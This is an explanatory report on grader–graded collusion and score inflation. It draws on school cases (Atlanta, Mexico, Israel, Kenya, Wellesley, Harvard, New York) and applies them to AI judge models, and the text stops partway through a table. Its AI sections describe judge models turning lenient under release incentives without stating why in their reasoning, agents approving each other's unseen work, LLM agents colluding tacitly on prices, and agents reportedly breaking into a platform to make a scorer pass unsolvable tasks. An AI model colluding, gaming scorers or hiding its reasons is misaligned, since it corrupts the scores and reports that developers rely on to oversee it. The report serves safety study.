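# How graders and the graded inflate scores together: evidence from schools and its use for AI systems that grade other AI systems

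## What it means for a grader and the graded to inflate a score together

Score inflation is the part of a score that exceeds what the work merits under the stated standard. It matters whenever someone relies on a score that someone else assigned, such as a school authority reading exam results or an AI developer reading a model's safety rating. The grader is whoever assigns the score, and the graded party is whoever did the work. When the grader gains from a high mark or sympathises with the person who gets it, marks can rise without the work improving. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1980s in terms of supervisors and the people they supervise. Much of the data comes from schools, and AI models now serve as both graders and graded parties.

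In a well-known case in Atlanta, teachers and principals changed students' answers on Georgia's 2009 Criterion-Referenced Competency Test to raise scores, as Samuels (2011) reported in *Investigators Offer a Look Inside Atlanta's Cheating Scandal*. The test was used both to judge students and to rank schools, according to Osunsami and Forer (2011) in *Atlanta Cheating*, so a higher score improved both the child's record and the school's standing. The investigators, whose findings the state released in July 2011, found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had cheated, 82 of whom confessed. They blamed mainly the pressure to meet targets. Although the children's scores rose, thousands missed remedial teaching because of the inflation, according to *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011).

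In the AI case, the grader is a judge model, which scores, ranks or passes another model's output. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. Between runs they changed only one sentence in the judge's instructions, about how the scores would affect the model being evaluated. Without that sentence, a judge from the DeepSeek-R1 family labelled 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful answers unsafe. The figure fell to 23.3% when the sentence said that high scores would lead to the other model's release to millions of users, even though the judge was offered nothing.

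### Principal, grader and graded party

The grader and the graded party form a triangle with a principal, who relies on the score and wants it to be accurate. The economist Jean Tirole gave this triangle its best-known formal treatment in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), where he put a supervisor between a principal and a productive agent and asked what happens if the agent can win the supervisor over. The 1985 working paper of the same title lists nine such triangles, including shareholder, manager and worker; restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter; and, closer to grading, the economics profession, the PhD adviser and the PhD student.

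The agent chooses how hard to work. The principal cannot see this choice, but the supervisor partly observes it and sends the principal a report. In Tirole's running example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer takes a sample of fixed size, estimates the number of faulty pieces and reports the estimate. The principal observes only that the pieces arrived, and the engineer can forge evidence to understate the faults.

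If the principal can see every payment within the firm, he can remove any gain from a false report by paying the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report contains. Because the model's supervisor dislikes risk, a fixed wage is also the cheapest way to hire one. The principal can then tie the worker's pay to the reported faults as safely as if he had inspected the pieces himself.

Suppose the worker can give the engineer something without the principal seeing. Tirole calls this a hidden transfer and expects that in practice it will rarely be money. The worker loses pay for each reported fault, so the two do best when the engineer reports as few faults as possible and they split the pay this saves. The report then no longer depends on the sample, so it carries no information, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer at all. This extreme result is specific to the example. If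 the principal can observe an outcome that tracks true quality, he can give the supervisor a reason to be strict by tying the supervisor's pay to that outcome.

Tirole's evidence that real supervisors behave this way came from what he called casual empiricism and from sociology, above all Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers. This is weak evidence of how large the problem is, but it fits the model's main prediction that hidden favours are easier to return between people who expect to keep dealing with each other. Tirole offered this as a reason why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also concluded that the risk of hidden deals, however long the parties have known each other, will tend to make organisations rely on impersonal rules and give supervisors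 less discretion.

A grader and the graded can also agree to skip the grading. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes the usual agreement, in which the supervisor misreports what they found, from one in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An examiner in the first kind of agreement reads a weak script and passes it, while an examiner in the second never opens the script and so has no finding to hide.

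### Four ways a score can rise

Tirole's worker and engineer strike a deal. A good deal of inflation involves no deal, and people often run four different things together.

An explicit agreement is the easiest to define, because the parties put it in words. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) applies a test that Shi and colleagues wrote for pairs of AI agents that judge each other's work. A transcript counts as an agreement if one agent promises to accept the other's work and the other promises the same in return, or if one proposes a rule for when both should accept work and the other adopts it. The test requires a quotation from the second agent, so an unanswered offer does not count.

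Tacit mutual leniency gets to the same place without the conversation. Each party marks generously because the other does, or because a harsh mark might bring one back. The economics comes from price-fixing. "Tacit collusion", as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) note in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, need involve no communication and may not be collusion at all in the legal sense. Their basic case has two firms that sell the same product. While both keep the price high, they share a profit of π in each period. A firm that undercuts takes all of π once, and the price war that follows leaves it nothing. If δ is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, holding the price pays when

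(π/2)(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π,

which works out as δ ≥ 1/2. With n firms the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, so larger groups find it harder to hold together.

Two graders who mark each other's work face the same threat of retaliation as two firms that keep their prices high together. But a firm that cuts its price wins its rival's customers, while a grader who becomes strict gains nothing unless the principal rewards strictness. Without that reward, even an impatient grader has little reason to become strict, so tacit leniency between graders may be easier to sustain than high prices between firms.

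Software can learn to collude on prices. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports similar behaviour in pairs of language models that weigh future profit heavily. Some differences between the agents weakened the collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not.

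One-sided sympathy needs only the grader. A teacher who cannot bring herself to fail a likeable student has made no agreement with the student, who may never find out. The judge models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment fit this description, at least by their behaviour. Over all combinations of judge, benchmark, type of answer and added sentence, 58 of 72 comparisons showed either more leniency or no change. Including the unchanged cases somewhat overstates the effect, since plain refusals were almost never judged "unsafe" to begin with and so left little room for more leniency. Borderline answers provide stronger evidence. On the benchmark with the fullest results, all three judges became more lenient towards them under every version of the sentence.

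Finally, the graded party can exploit a grader who is honest but fallible, as a student does by copying from a neighbour in an exam. In a Mexican experiment summarised by the American Economic Association, cheating was significantly more common where students could earn cash for their results. Software graders can be exploited too. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The investigators found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that could not be solved. The agents worked together without the scorer's involvement.

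Some writers use the word "collusion" only for explicit agreement. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a common definition: a secret agreement to violate the rules, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at others' expense. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply the word more broadly, to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They note that it may be hard to ascribe an intention to a simple system, and that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from humans.

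The second argument is stronger where graders may be models, so this report uses "collusion" broadly to mean conduct by which a grader and a graded party, or two graders of each other, keep up scores that the rules do not support, with or without an agreement. The principal receives the same wrong score either way. Sympathy and exploitation also inflate scores, but they are not collusion even in this broad sense, because only one side acts. It is still useful to name the kind of inflation each time, because the remedies differ. Reading the messages between two graders may reveal an agreement but will not reveal sympathy, and changing a grader's pay does not help if the grader was honest and got fooled.

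### When a grader adds a point

A small inequality helps to keep the motives apart. It is a home-made illustration, not a result of Tirole's or anyone else's, and the numbers in it are arbitrary. A grader adds an undeserved point when

a·b + s > q·F + h.

The left side contains the grader's reasons to add the point. The graded party gains b from it, and a is the share of that gain that reaches the grader, whether as a bonus, a better school ranking or a returned favour. Sympathy, s, is how much the grader values the graded party's good fortune for its own sake. On the right side, q is the chance that the grader is caught, F is the penalty, and h is how much the grader minds being dishonest even if nobody notices.

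Suppose the point is worth 100 to a student, a tenth of that reaches the teacher, and the teacher has no special sympathy for this student. The left side is 0.1 × 100 + 0 = 10. With a 5% chance of a penalty of 100 and a cost of dishonesty of 3, the right side is 0.05 × 100 + 3 = 8, so the teacher adds the point. If a were zero, the left side would be 0 and the mark would stay honest. A smaller change, such as the principal catching 8% of cases instead of 5%, would also keep it honest, because the right side would rise to 11.

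Setting a to zero corresponds to Tirole's fixed wage, and the same proviso applies, because a has to include hidden payments and gifts. If a teacher on a flat salary expects presents from grateful parents, a is not zero. Tirole's supervisor cares only about income, which amounts to assuming that s and h are both zero. If the grader has some sympathy, fixed pay may not be enough. With a = 0 and s = 9, the comparison is 9 against 8, and the grader adds the point again.

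The inequality applies differently to each of the four kinds of inflation. In an explicit agreement, the grader's share is whatever the two sides agreed. Between tacitly lenient graders, a·b is the value of the generous mark that comes back later. Sympathy enters only through s. The inequality doesn't apply to the exploited grader, who never decides to add an undeserved point; the graded party makes its own comparison of gain and risk. Atlanta shows that a shared reward can inflate scores without a deal between the two sides. The teachers' share came from school targets, and the investigators' outline doesn't mention the children playing any part.

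### How models grade models

A language model reads and writes text, so it can grade with little more than a prompt. The developer supplies the standard, the question and the answer, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, had their judge models write "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" on its own line. Human graders are slow and expensive, and developers now use judge models for public rankings, safety tests and release decisions.

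A score can also change the model that receives it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Luo and colleagues use a version that compares several attempts at the same task. The program subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 6, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the last answer gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices behind the last answer and less likely to repeat those behind the others.

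That calculation is the same whether or not the 8 was deserved. Luo and colleagues took their scores from fixed rules, but a developer can use a judge model's scores in the same calculation. If the fourth answer got its 8 by flattering the judge, the model being trained learns to flatter. Like an inflated school mark, an inflated training reward misleads whoever reads it, but it also teaches the graded model how to get another one.

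Agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools) can also review each other, as when one checks another's code before it goes into use. Each agent then takes turns grading and being graded. In the game that Luo and colleagues study, pairs of agents gradually start approving work without having seen its records. The worker and the reviewer often share the same weights, so training that rewards the worker can also change the reviewer.

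The symbols of the inequality have rough counterparts in all three arrangements.

| Symbol | For a teacher | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| a·b | A bonus or ranking that rises with students' marks | A training reward, or an incentive in the prompt, that rises with the score it gives |
| s | Reluctance to fail a student | A learned tendency to spare another model |
| q | The chance that a second marker or an audit finds the extra point | The chance that a rule check, a second score or a monitor finds it |
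| F | Dismissal or prosecution | A negative reward in training, or loss of tools and access |
| h | Conscience | A trained tendency to keep to the stated standard |

The inequality can describe a model even if nothing in the model resembles a wish for gain, because it can be read as a statement about which behaviour training makes frequent. If awarding undeserved points gains a grader more reward than it loses, training will favour a grader that awards them. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about markets, where AI systems can come to collude without their developers intending it, because collusion is profitable.

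The penalty F can be translated quite literally. Idowu and colleagues describe work by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned tacit collusion until the researchers added a penalty for above-average prices to the learning rule. As the penalty grew, the measured collusion fell towards zero. But such a penalty works only through training, so a model whose weights no longer change cannot learn from it. A developer can also release a slightly altered version of a sanctioned model under a new name.

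Sympathy is the least certain of the translations. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training disposed their judges to avoid conflict. They had expected that adding a sentence to the prompt promising release to millions of users would make the judges stricter, but it made all three more lenient on borderline answers. The experiment varied the prompt and not the judges' training, so it cannot show where the leniency comes from. They also ran a keyword search on one judge's written reasoning and found no mention of the added sentence in 4,560 judgments. This puts q close to zero for any monitor that relies on the judge to state its reason in writing.

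## School experiments that rewarded teachers, students or both

Schools are one of the few places where researchers have changed who gains from a higher score and measured the effect. From 2008 to 2011, the Mexican programme Aligning Learning Incentives (ALI) paid cash for results in mathematics. In *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2012) describe how they randomly assigned 88 high schools with over 40,000 students to four groups, where the money went to students, teachers, both or nobody. They believe it was the first randomised trial to pay both students and teachers.

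### Cash for mathematics in Mexico

In 20 "students-only" schools, a 10th-grader who rose from the lowest of four levels to the next earned 4,000 pesos, about $360 at the time, and a rise to the top level earned 15,000. In 20 "teachers-only" schools, mathematics teachers received 5% of what their students would have earned under the student scheme, minus a small penalty for students who fell back. A full-time teacher with 200 students who averaged 2,500 pesos each would get 25,000 pesos, or 10 to 15% of a year's salary.

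Another 20 "joint" schools combined the two schemes and also rewarded people for each other's results. Students in grades 10 and 11 received 1% of their classmates' winnings on top of their own. Mathematics teachers received a quarter of their mathematics colleagues' average bonus, and principals received half of the average mathematics teacher's bonus. The remaining 28 schools were the control group.

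Representatives of the education ministry's state offices ran the tests without any involvement from school staff. They brought the papers on the day, watched each class and took every copy away afterwards.

Copying shows up in multiple-choice answers because two students who work alone rarely choose many of the same wrong options. George Wesolowsky, who analysed the answer sheets for Behrman and colleagues, used a model that estimates each student's chance of getting each question right from the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and assumes all wrong options are equally likely. Suppose a question has four options, and two students have a 60% and a 50% chance of getting it right. They are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and choose the same wrong option with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07, so they match by chance about 37% of the time. The model is applied to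 every question and every pair of students, and the analyst chooses how many matches are too many. Behrman and colleagues set this limit low enough that they expected to accuse at least one honest pair, so they treat their count of copiers as an upper bound.

*Cheating and Incentives* (Martinelli, Parker and colleagues, 2018) set the limit differently. It estimated how often answers match by chance by comparing students who sat the test in different classrooms, who could hardly have copied from each other. It counted classmates as cheating only if their answers matched more often than that.

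By this measure, 5 to 7.5% of students cheated even in the control schools, though some of them were probably honest. A limit based on honest pairs still catches a few of them, and every student belongs to many pairs. If one honest pair in 1,000 exceeded the limit, about 4% of honest students in a class of 40 would appear in at least one suspicious pair (1 − 0.999³⁹ ≈ 0.038, treating the pairs as independent). That rate is invented, but even one so low would account for much of the cheating measured in the control group. Classmates also share a teacher and may have learned the same mistakes, which a comparison across classrooms can miss. Martinelli, however, suspects that the control rate is about normal for high school students, according to the American Economic Association's *Learning to cheat* (2018). The differences between groups are more reliable than any single rate, since similar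 false alarms should occur in all four groups.

In the students-only schools, 11% of students cheated in the first year, about 27% in the second and 30% in the third. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, the results in the joint schools were "nearly identical". The study's 2015 discussion paper gives the same figures for the students-only schools but 7%, 23.5% and 32% for the joint schools, so the two groups were more alike in the later years than in the first. The table shows the cheating rates beside Behrman and colleagues' estimates of the students' gains in mathematics, with the effect of copying removed. The gains are for the class that entered 10th grade in 2008 and are measured in standard deviations above the control group. A gain of 0.1 moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

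| Schools | Students who cheated, years 1 to 3 | Gain after correction, years 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Students-only | 11%, 27%, 30% | 0.17, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Teachers-only | 7% to about 10% | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 |
| Joint | 7%, 23.5%, 32% | 0.31, 0.44, 0.57 |
| Control | 5% to 7.5% | (baseline) |

The two teams disagree about how much cheating there was. Behrman and colleagues' highest figures, for 11th-graders in the third year, are 19.8% in the students-only schools and 23.8% in the joint schools. These are lower than Martinelli and colleagues' overall rates, even though Behrman and colleagues meant theirs as an upper bound. Behrman and colleagues' figures leave out some of the students who supplied the answers, which may explain part of the gap. The teams agree that cheating rose where students could earn money and hardly rose where only teachers could.

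Cheating spread after the first payments. Students in the first year may not have known about the scheme, or may not have believed that the cash would arrive. Cheating also varied greatly between classrooms, even within the same school. In one school, no students cheated in one classroom, while more than 75% copied in another.

The rules in the students-only schools gave nothing to a student who let a neighbour copy. In the joint schools, that student would get 1% of the neighbour's winnings, or at most 150 pesos. Copying was about equally common in both, so it did not depend on an official shared reward. The copier's prize was enough of a motive, and any help from the other student must have come from friendship, an expected favour or a private payment.

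### How much the Mexican students learned

To correct for copying, Behrman and colleagues replaced each copier's score with one predicted from control students who had not copied and had done equally well on earlier tests. Large gains remained in the schools that rewarded only students or both students and teachers, but almost none remained in the schools that rewarded only teachers. Behrman and colleagues suggest that extra teaching has little effect on students who make only the minimum effort, so teacher bonuses become useful once students have a reason to work.

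Students nevertheless obtained about 65 to 72% of the programme's payments through cheating, according to the American Economic Association. This is compatible with the other students learning a moderate amount, because the programme paid students who reached a high enough level, and a minority with implausible gains could collect most of the money. In the joint schools in the second year, copiers scored 191 points higher than on their 9th-grade test, on a scale where 100 points is one standard deviation. Students outside any suspicious pair scored only 9 points higher.

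The learning estimates also have weaknesses. If the higher cheating rates estimated by Martinelli and colleagues are right, the correction may have missed some copiers. Control students also had little reason to try hard, because the test earned them nothing. If test-day effort explains the whole advantage of the schools that rewarded only students, the gain in the joint schools shrinks to between 0.17 and 0.34 in the third year, depending on the grade.

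Results on the national mathematics test are harder to dismiss. Students took it in 12th grade, and it did not affect that year's payments. In the third year, the students-only schools scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on it than the control schools. The joint schools scored 0.18 higher, but the standard error was 0.14, so that difference could be due to chance. The national test covered quite different material, and students may have saved their effort for the test that paid, so these results do not refute the gains, but they do make the gains look narrower than they do in the table.

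The experiment is a limited test of graders because its precautions kept teachers from having access to the papers. Behrman and colleagues found no evidence that teachers cheated. About 30% of the questions were repeated every year, and scores rose no more on those questions than on the others, which suggests that teachers had not obtained old papers to drill. Most of the collusion was among students, and the marking was honest. The experiment does not show how teachers would respond to the same bonus if they could alter answer sheets, although economists who studied Chicago's public schools did find outright cheating by teachers.

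### An Israeli bonus with no sign of inflated marks

Lavy (2009), in *Performance Pay and Teachers’ Effort, Productivity, and Grading Ethics*, studied teachers who marked part of the score that decided their own bonus. In 2001, 629 teachers in 48 Israeli high schools competed for awards of $1,750 to $7,500 per class, when the average high-school teacher earned about $30,000 a year. The awards depended on results in the national matriculation exams, which students need for university. A final score is normally the average of two marks. Outside examiners who do not know the student's name, school or teacher grade the national exam, and the student's own teacher grades a school exam that mimics it.

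The outside mark is an audit score, a second score for the same work or skill from a source with no stake in the first. If teachers had marked more generously because of the bonus, school marks should have risen relative to national marks in the schools with the bonus. Lavy compared the gap between school and national marks in these schools with the gap in similar schools without the bonus, in 2001 and the year before, and found no inflation in mathematics or English.

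The estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect. One of Lavy's samples comes close to a randomised trial, because data errors led administrators to admit some schools more or less by accident. In that sample, the mathematics gap in the bonus schools relative to the others went from −0.06 standard deviations in 2000 to +0.07 in 2001. This is a move towards leniency, but the standard errors are 0.08 and 0.09. In the largest sample, the relative gap stayed at −0.07.

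Several features of the design may have discouraged teachers from inflating marks. Since 1996 the education ministry had compared school marks with national marks. If a school's average was at least 20 points above the national average, on a scale of 100, and the gap was statistically significant, the ministry cut the weight of the school mark from 50% to 30% or even 10%. The bonus scheme also disqualified teachers who broke these rules. In the inequality, q and F were both well above zero. But Lavy points out that a teacher could add many points and stay within the limit, and marking had been just as impartial before the bonus. Either professional ethics or the ministry's checks, which were in force in both years, could explain that.

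The competition may also have discouraged teachers from helping each other inflate scores. It ranked teachers against colleagues of the same subject in the same school, so a teacher who helped a colleague's class risked losing money. In a Mexican joint school, by contrast, a mathematics teacher gained from a colleague's success. Competition does not stop a teacher from acting alone to inflate scores, however. The scheme also ran for only one year, which may matter because Mexican students cheated much more from the second year on.

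Lavy's scheme also gave teachers no reason to hold students back in one exam to look better in the next, because it ranked each class by how far its results exceeded a prediction that left out earlier scores. ALI, however, gave students a reason to score low at first. A student who expected to finish both 10th and 11th grade at the second-lowest level would earn 2,500 pesos by being honest, and 4,000 by deliberately scoring at the lowest level in 10th grade and then moving up in 11th.

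The Israeli bonus also improved results on the externally marked exams, and teachers reported giving more extra lessons and grouping students by ability more often. Lavy later followed up the same students and found benefits after they had left school. He thinks their better matriculation results are the most likely cause. This suggests real learning but does not prove it, since a better certificate helps a student get into university however the student got it.

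### Gains that stayed close to the formula

Scores can rise without much learning even if nobody cheats. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 Kenyan primary schools, half of them chosen at random for a prize scheme. Teachers in the winning schools received goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary, based on the school's results in government exams. To discourage teachers from keeping weak students away from the exams, the scheme gave each absent student 15 points in most subjects, less than the roughly 25 a student could expect from guessing.

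Schools with the prizes scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on the reward formula in the first year and 0.22 higher in the second. The year after the scheme ended, the difference was 0.03 and not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the second-year gain came from students who would otherwise have missed the exam. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework.

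Glewwe and colleagues also gave the students exams that had no link to the prizes. In the second year, when these exams consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, the prizes' effect on scores was close to zero, compared with 0.14 on the government's multiple-choice exams. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two effects differ, but together with the extra coaching they suggest that teachers mainly taught students how to handle one kind of exam. The government scores accurately recorded how students did on those exams, but a school authority that read them as a measure of general learning would have been misled.

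Peru tried a much larger scheme in 2015, with bonuses of over a month's salary for staff in the top 20% of comparable schools. The ranking depended mainly on 8th-graders' standardised test scores and did not include the marks teachers gave in class. Bellés-Obrero and Lombardi (2019), in *Teacher Performance Pay and Student Learning*, compared the class marks of 8th-graders with those of 9th-graders in the same schools, before and after the bonus began. They found no effect on marks and could rule out a rise of more than 0.017 standard deviations. They interpret this as evidence that the bonus did not improve learning. The result also fits the prediction that a bonus will not inflate marks that don't affect who receives it.

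### When students rate their professors

University teachers grade their students and are rated by them, so each side can gain from the other's generosity. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) notes that critics have long suspected that grade inflation reflects a trade of good grades for good ratings. The trade could be tacit, since a teacher known for easy marking can expect better ratings from a whole class.

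A correlation between high grades and high ratings is poor evidence that teachers and students trade one for the other, because students who learn more from a good teacher deserve better grades and have reason to rate the teacher highly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs grades to change for some reason other than the quality of teaching.

In autumn 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, began capping the average grade at 3.33, or a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least 10 students. Professors could exceed the cap if they explained in writing why a class deserved it. Most science departments and economics already graded below the cap, so Butcher and colleagues could compare them with the departments that had to change. Their data covered 104,454 grades from 1998 to 2008.

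The policy lowered grades in the affected departments by about 0.17 points, a sixth of a letter grade, compared with other departments. Students there became 14 percentage points less likely to receive a straight A. Professors complied by spreading out grades at the top, and they gave very low grades hardly more often than before. From spring 2006, average grades in these departments rose slightly above the cap again.

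Students also gave the affected professors lower ratings. This is better evidence than a correlation that students reward lenient grading, because grades fell as a result of a college-wide rule rather than a sudden decline in teaching. Still, students may have taken out their dislike of the policy on the professors who had to apply it, and professors may have set harder work to justify lower grades. The mix of students also changed somewhat, since enrolment in the affected departments fell relative to the rest. Even if students do reward leniency, the effect of the cap on ratings does not show that professors grade leniently to get better ratings.

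Ratings may not be the main reason teachers grade leniently. Butcher and colleagues note that a department with few students may face cuts, so its staff have a reason to attract students with higher grades. They also cite suggestions that a weak argument in an essay is harder to prove wrong than a faulty calculation, which makes strict marking slower and more unpleasant for humanities teachers. These pressures help explain why a common limit can work when individual restraint doesn't, since a professor who becomes strict alone loses students to lenient colleagues. Wellesley's cap made only some departments stricter, because others already graded below it, and the affected departments lost both enrolments and majors relative to those others.

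The effects on students were uneven. Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.36 points for Black students and 0.30 for students with low verbal test scores. Butcher and colleagues attribute this to earlier grades being so bunched near the top that they hid differences between students. If so, the new grades were more informative, and the change hurt the students who had gained most from the old ones.

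### Harvard's cap on A's

In May 2026 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences also voted to cap A's. In most undergraduate courses, teachers may give A's to at most 20% of the students plus four more, according to the Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). The four extra A's raise the limit most in small classes. A seminar of 10 can award six A's, or 60%, while a lecture course of 100 can award 24. The rule takes effect in autumn 2027, so there are no results yet to compare with Wellesley's, although the dean of undergraduate education has urged teachers to follow it already.

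Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, bases the case for a cap on the rising share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses, which went from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% in the past academic year. Better students or better teaching might explain some of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling in ten years.

Harvard limits the number of A's, while Wellesley limits the average grade. A Harvard professor can therefore give an A− to everyone who misses out on an A, and Rinard wants all truly excellent work to earn at least an A−. At Wellesley, a class full of A−'s would average about 3.67 and break the rule. Harvard's limit should make A's rarer, but lower grades could still inflate up to an A−.

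Neither kind of cap checks whether a particular grade is right. A professor with two undeserving favourites can still give both an A, at the expense of two better students. In an exceptionally strong class, a cap forces some grades below what the work merits. The editorial board of Harvard's student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, objects on these grounds in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026). It argues that a common standard is not the same as a common distribution, and gives the example of advanced mathematics courses that only well-prepared students enter. Some performing-arts courses have responded to the cap by replacing impressions with more concrete criteria, which might improve accuracy. Others are considering dropping letter grades, which would avoid the cap.

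Caps also raise fears that classmates will feed each other wrong answers. Yu (2026), in *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends*, describes these fears but expects cooperation to survive because many problem sets are too hard to do alone. A proposed cap at Yale has raised similar worries, which The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) dismisses on the grounds that some competition is healthy. Numerical targets can also fail politically. In 2014, Inside Higher Ed reported that a committee at another university had found that its targets were undermining the goals they were meant to serve.

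### From school bonuses to shared rewards for models

None of these schemes had a grader who controlled the whole score, shared in the gain and faced no check. A developer could create that combination by training a judge model on the same reward as the model it scores. The Israeli result offers little reassurance about such a judge, because Israeli teachers controlled only half of the score and knew that the ministry would compare it with the other half. Teachers also have professional habits that a bonus may not change within a year. Reinforcement learning acts directly on a model's habits, so the judge's h, its resistance to giving a false score, could shrink during training.

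The Mexican copying figures apply more directly to AI systems, because the students colluded even though the marking was honest and the program's rules gave most of them little or no reward for each other's scores. A developer who rewards several agents separately and lets them see each other's answers creates much the same situation, even before the agents start to approve each other's work. Copying could also spread faster among agents, since copies of one model share the same weights and so acquire a new habit all at once. The Mexican students had to find out that the money was real, and their habits differed from one classroom to the next.

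Grade caps and tournaments have a rough counterpart in AI training that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same task. If four answers deserve 6, 6, 6 and 8 and a judge adds a point to each, the average also rises by a point and the training signal stays the same. Uniform leniency therefore does no damage to the training, although it misleads a developer who reads the raw scores. An extra point for only one of the answers would still distort the signal. The comparison also discards information, as a cap does in a strong class. Four poor answers with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3 produce the same signal as the original four.

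## Marking in students' own schools and the pull of the pass mark

For many years, teachers in New York controlled a student's whole score, unlike the Israeli and Mexican teachers. They marked the state's high-school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, in the students' own schools. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) uses 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010 to estimate how many scores teachers had raised.

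Scores ran from 0 to 100, with two pass marks. A student needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the most basic diploma, and at least 65 in each for the more prestigious Regents diploma. The state gradually abolished the basic diploma for most students, who then needed at least 65 in each core subject to graduate. An advanced diploma required 65 in further exams in mathematics, science and a foreign language.

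Most exams combined multiple-choice questions with open questions or essays, which left graders some discretion. Only graders had the chart that converted raw points into the final score, so a student could hardly aim for exactly 65. In mathematics and science, the rules required different teachers to re-mark the open questions on scripts that scored from 60 to 64, just below the pass mark, but not on scripts just above it. Principals could also order re-marking for scripts that scored from 50 to 54.

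### How to estimate bunching

In a large group, the number of students at each score normally changes smoothly from one score to the next. Bunching is an excess of scores just above a pass mark and a shortage just below it. To measure it, an analyst has to estimate how many students would have got each score if nobody had adjusted any marks.

Dee and colleagues began by counting the exams at each score. They used only each student's first attempt in each subject, because students who fail try again until they pass, and this alone would pile up scores above the pass mark. They also corrected for unevenness in the charts that convert raw scores to final scores, because it can create spikes that look like cheating. On one biology exam in 2004, two raw scores converted to 77, so 1,820 students got a 77, while about 915 got a 76 and a similar number got a 78.

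They then identified the range of scores that graders might have changed. They based the lower ends, 50 and 60, on the re-marking rule. The upper end depended on the subject. In mathematics and science, a grader could usually add enough partial credit to land exactly on 65. In English, one more raw point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67, so the range had to extend higher.

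Next, they fitted a smooth curve (a sixth-degree polynomial) to the scores outside these ranges and extended it across them. The gap between the curve and the actual scores gives the estimate:

inflated scores = ½ × [(predicted − actual, below the pass mark) + (actual − predicted, at or just above it)]

Each bracket sums over the scores in its part of the range. Both count the same students, the first where they are missing and the second where they turn up, so averaging the two counts reduces the error. In New York the two counts were similar.

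In an invented example, the curve predicts 20 students at each score from 60 to 65, but only 12 students got each score from 60 to 64, and 58 got a 65, the pass mark. The shortage is 5 × 8 = 40 and the excess is 58 − 20 = 38, so the estimate is their average, 39 inflated scores. The curve placed 100 students just below the pass mark, so graders lifted about 39% of them over it.

In the real data, graders inflated about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all the core exams. A school at the 10th percentile inflated 24% of these near misses and a school at the 90th percentile 56%, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero.

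The method detects only abrupt changes at the pass mark. If teachers had added three points to every script, the whole curve would have moved right and stayed smooth. The 6% therefore estimates how often graders pushed students over the pass mark, and it doesn't include any general leniency.

The city's younger students provide a good comparison for testing whether something about high-stakes tests other than the graders produces such jumps. Their tests in grades three to eight also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and the scores show no jump. A 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions did have jumps, although smaller ones than similar exams, and these are hard to explain by generous marking of essays.

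### Two reforms that ended the practice

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times published analyses of the strange score patterns. In May the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-marking scripts just below the pass mark, and the instructions for the June exams allowed teachers in every subject to rate each open question only once. In October the board decided that, from January 2013, teachers would no longer mark their own students' exams. For the June 2012 exams, 164 of the 330 high schools in the study joined a New York City pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the scripts at central sites.

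The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that graders raised to 65 or above. The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% average because they leave out the 55 mark, which hardly mattered by then.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | In the students' own school, with re-marking |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | In the students' own school, no re-marking |
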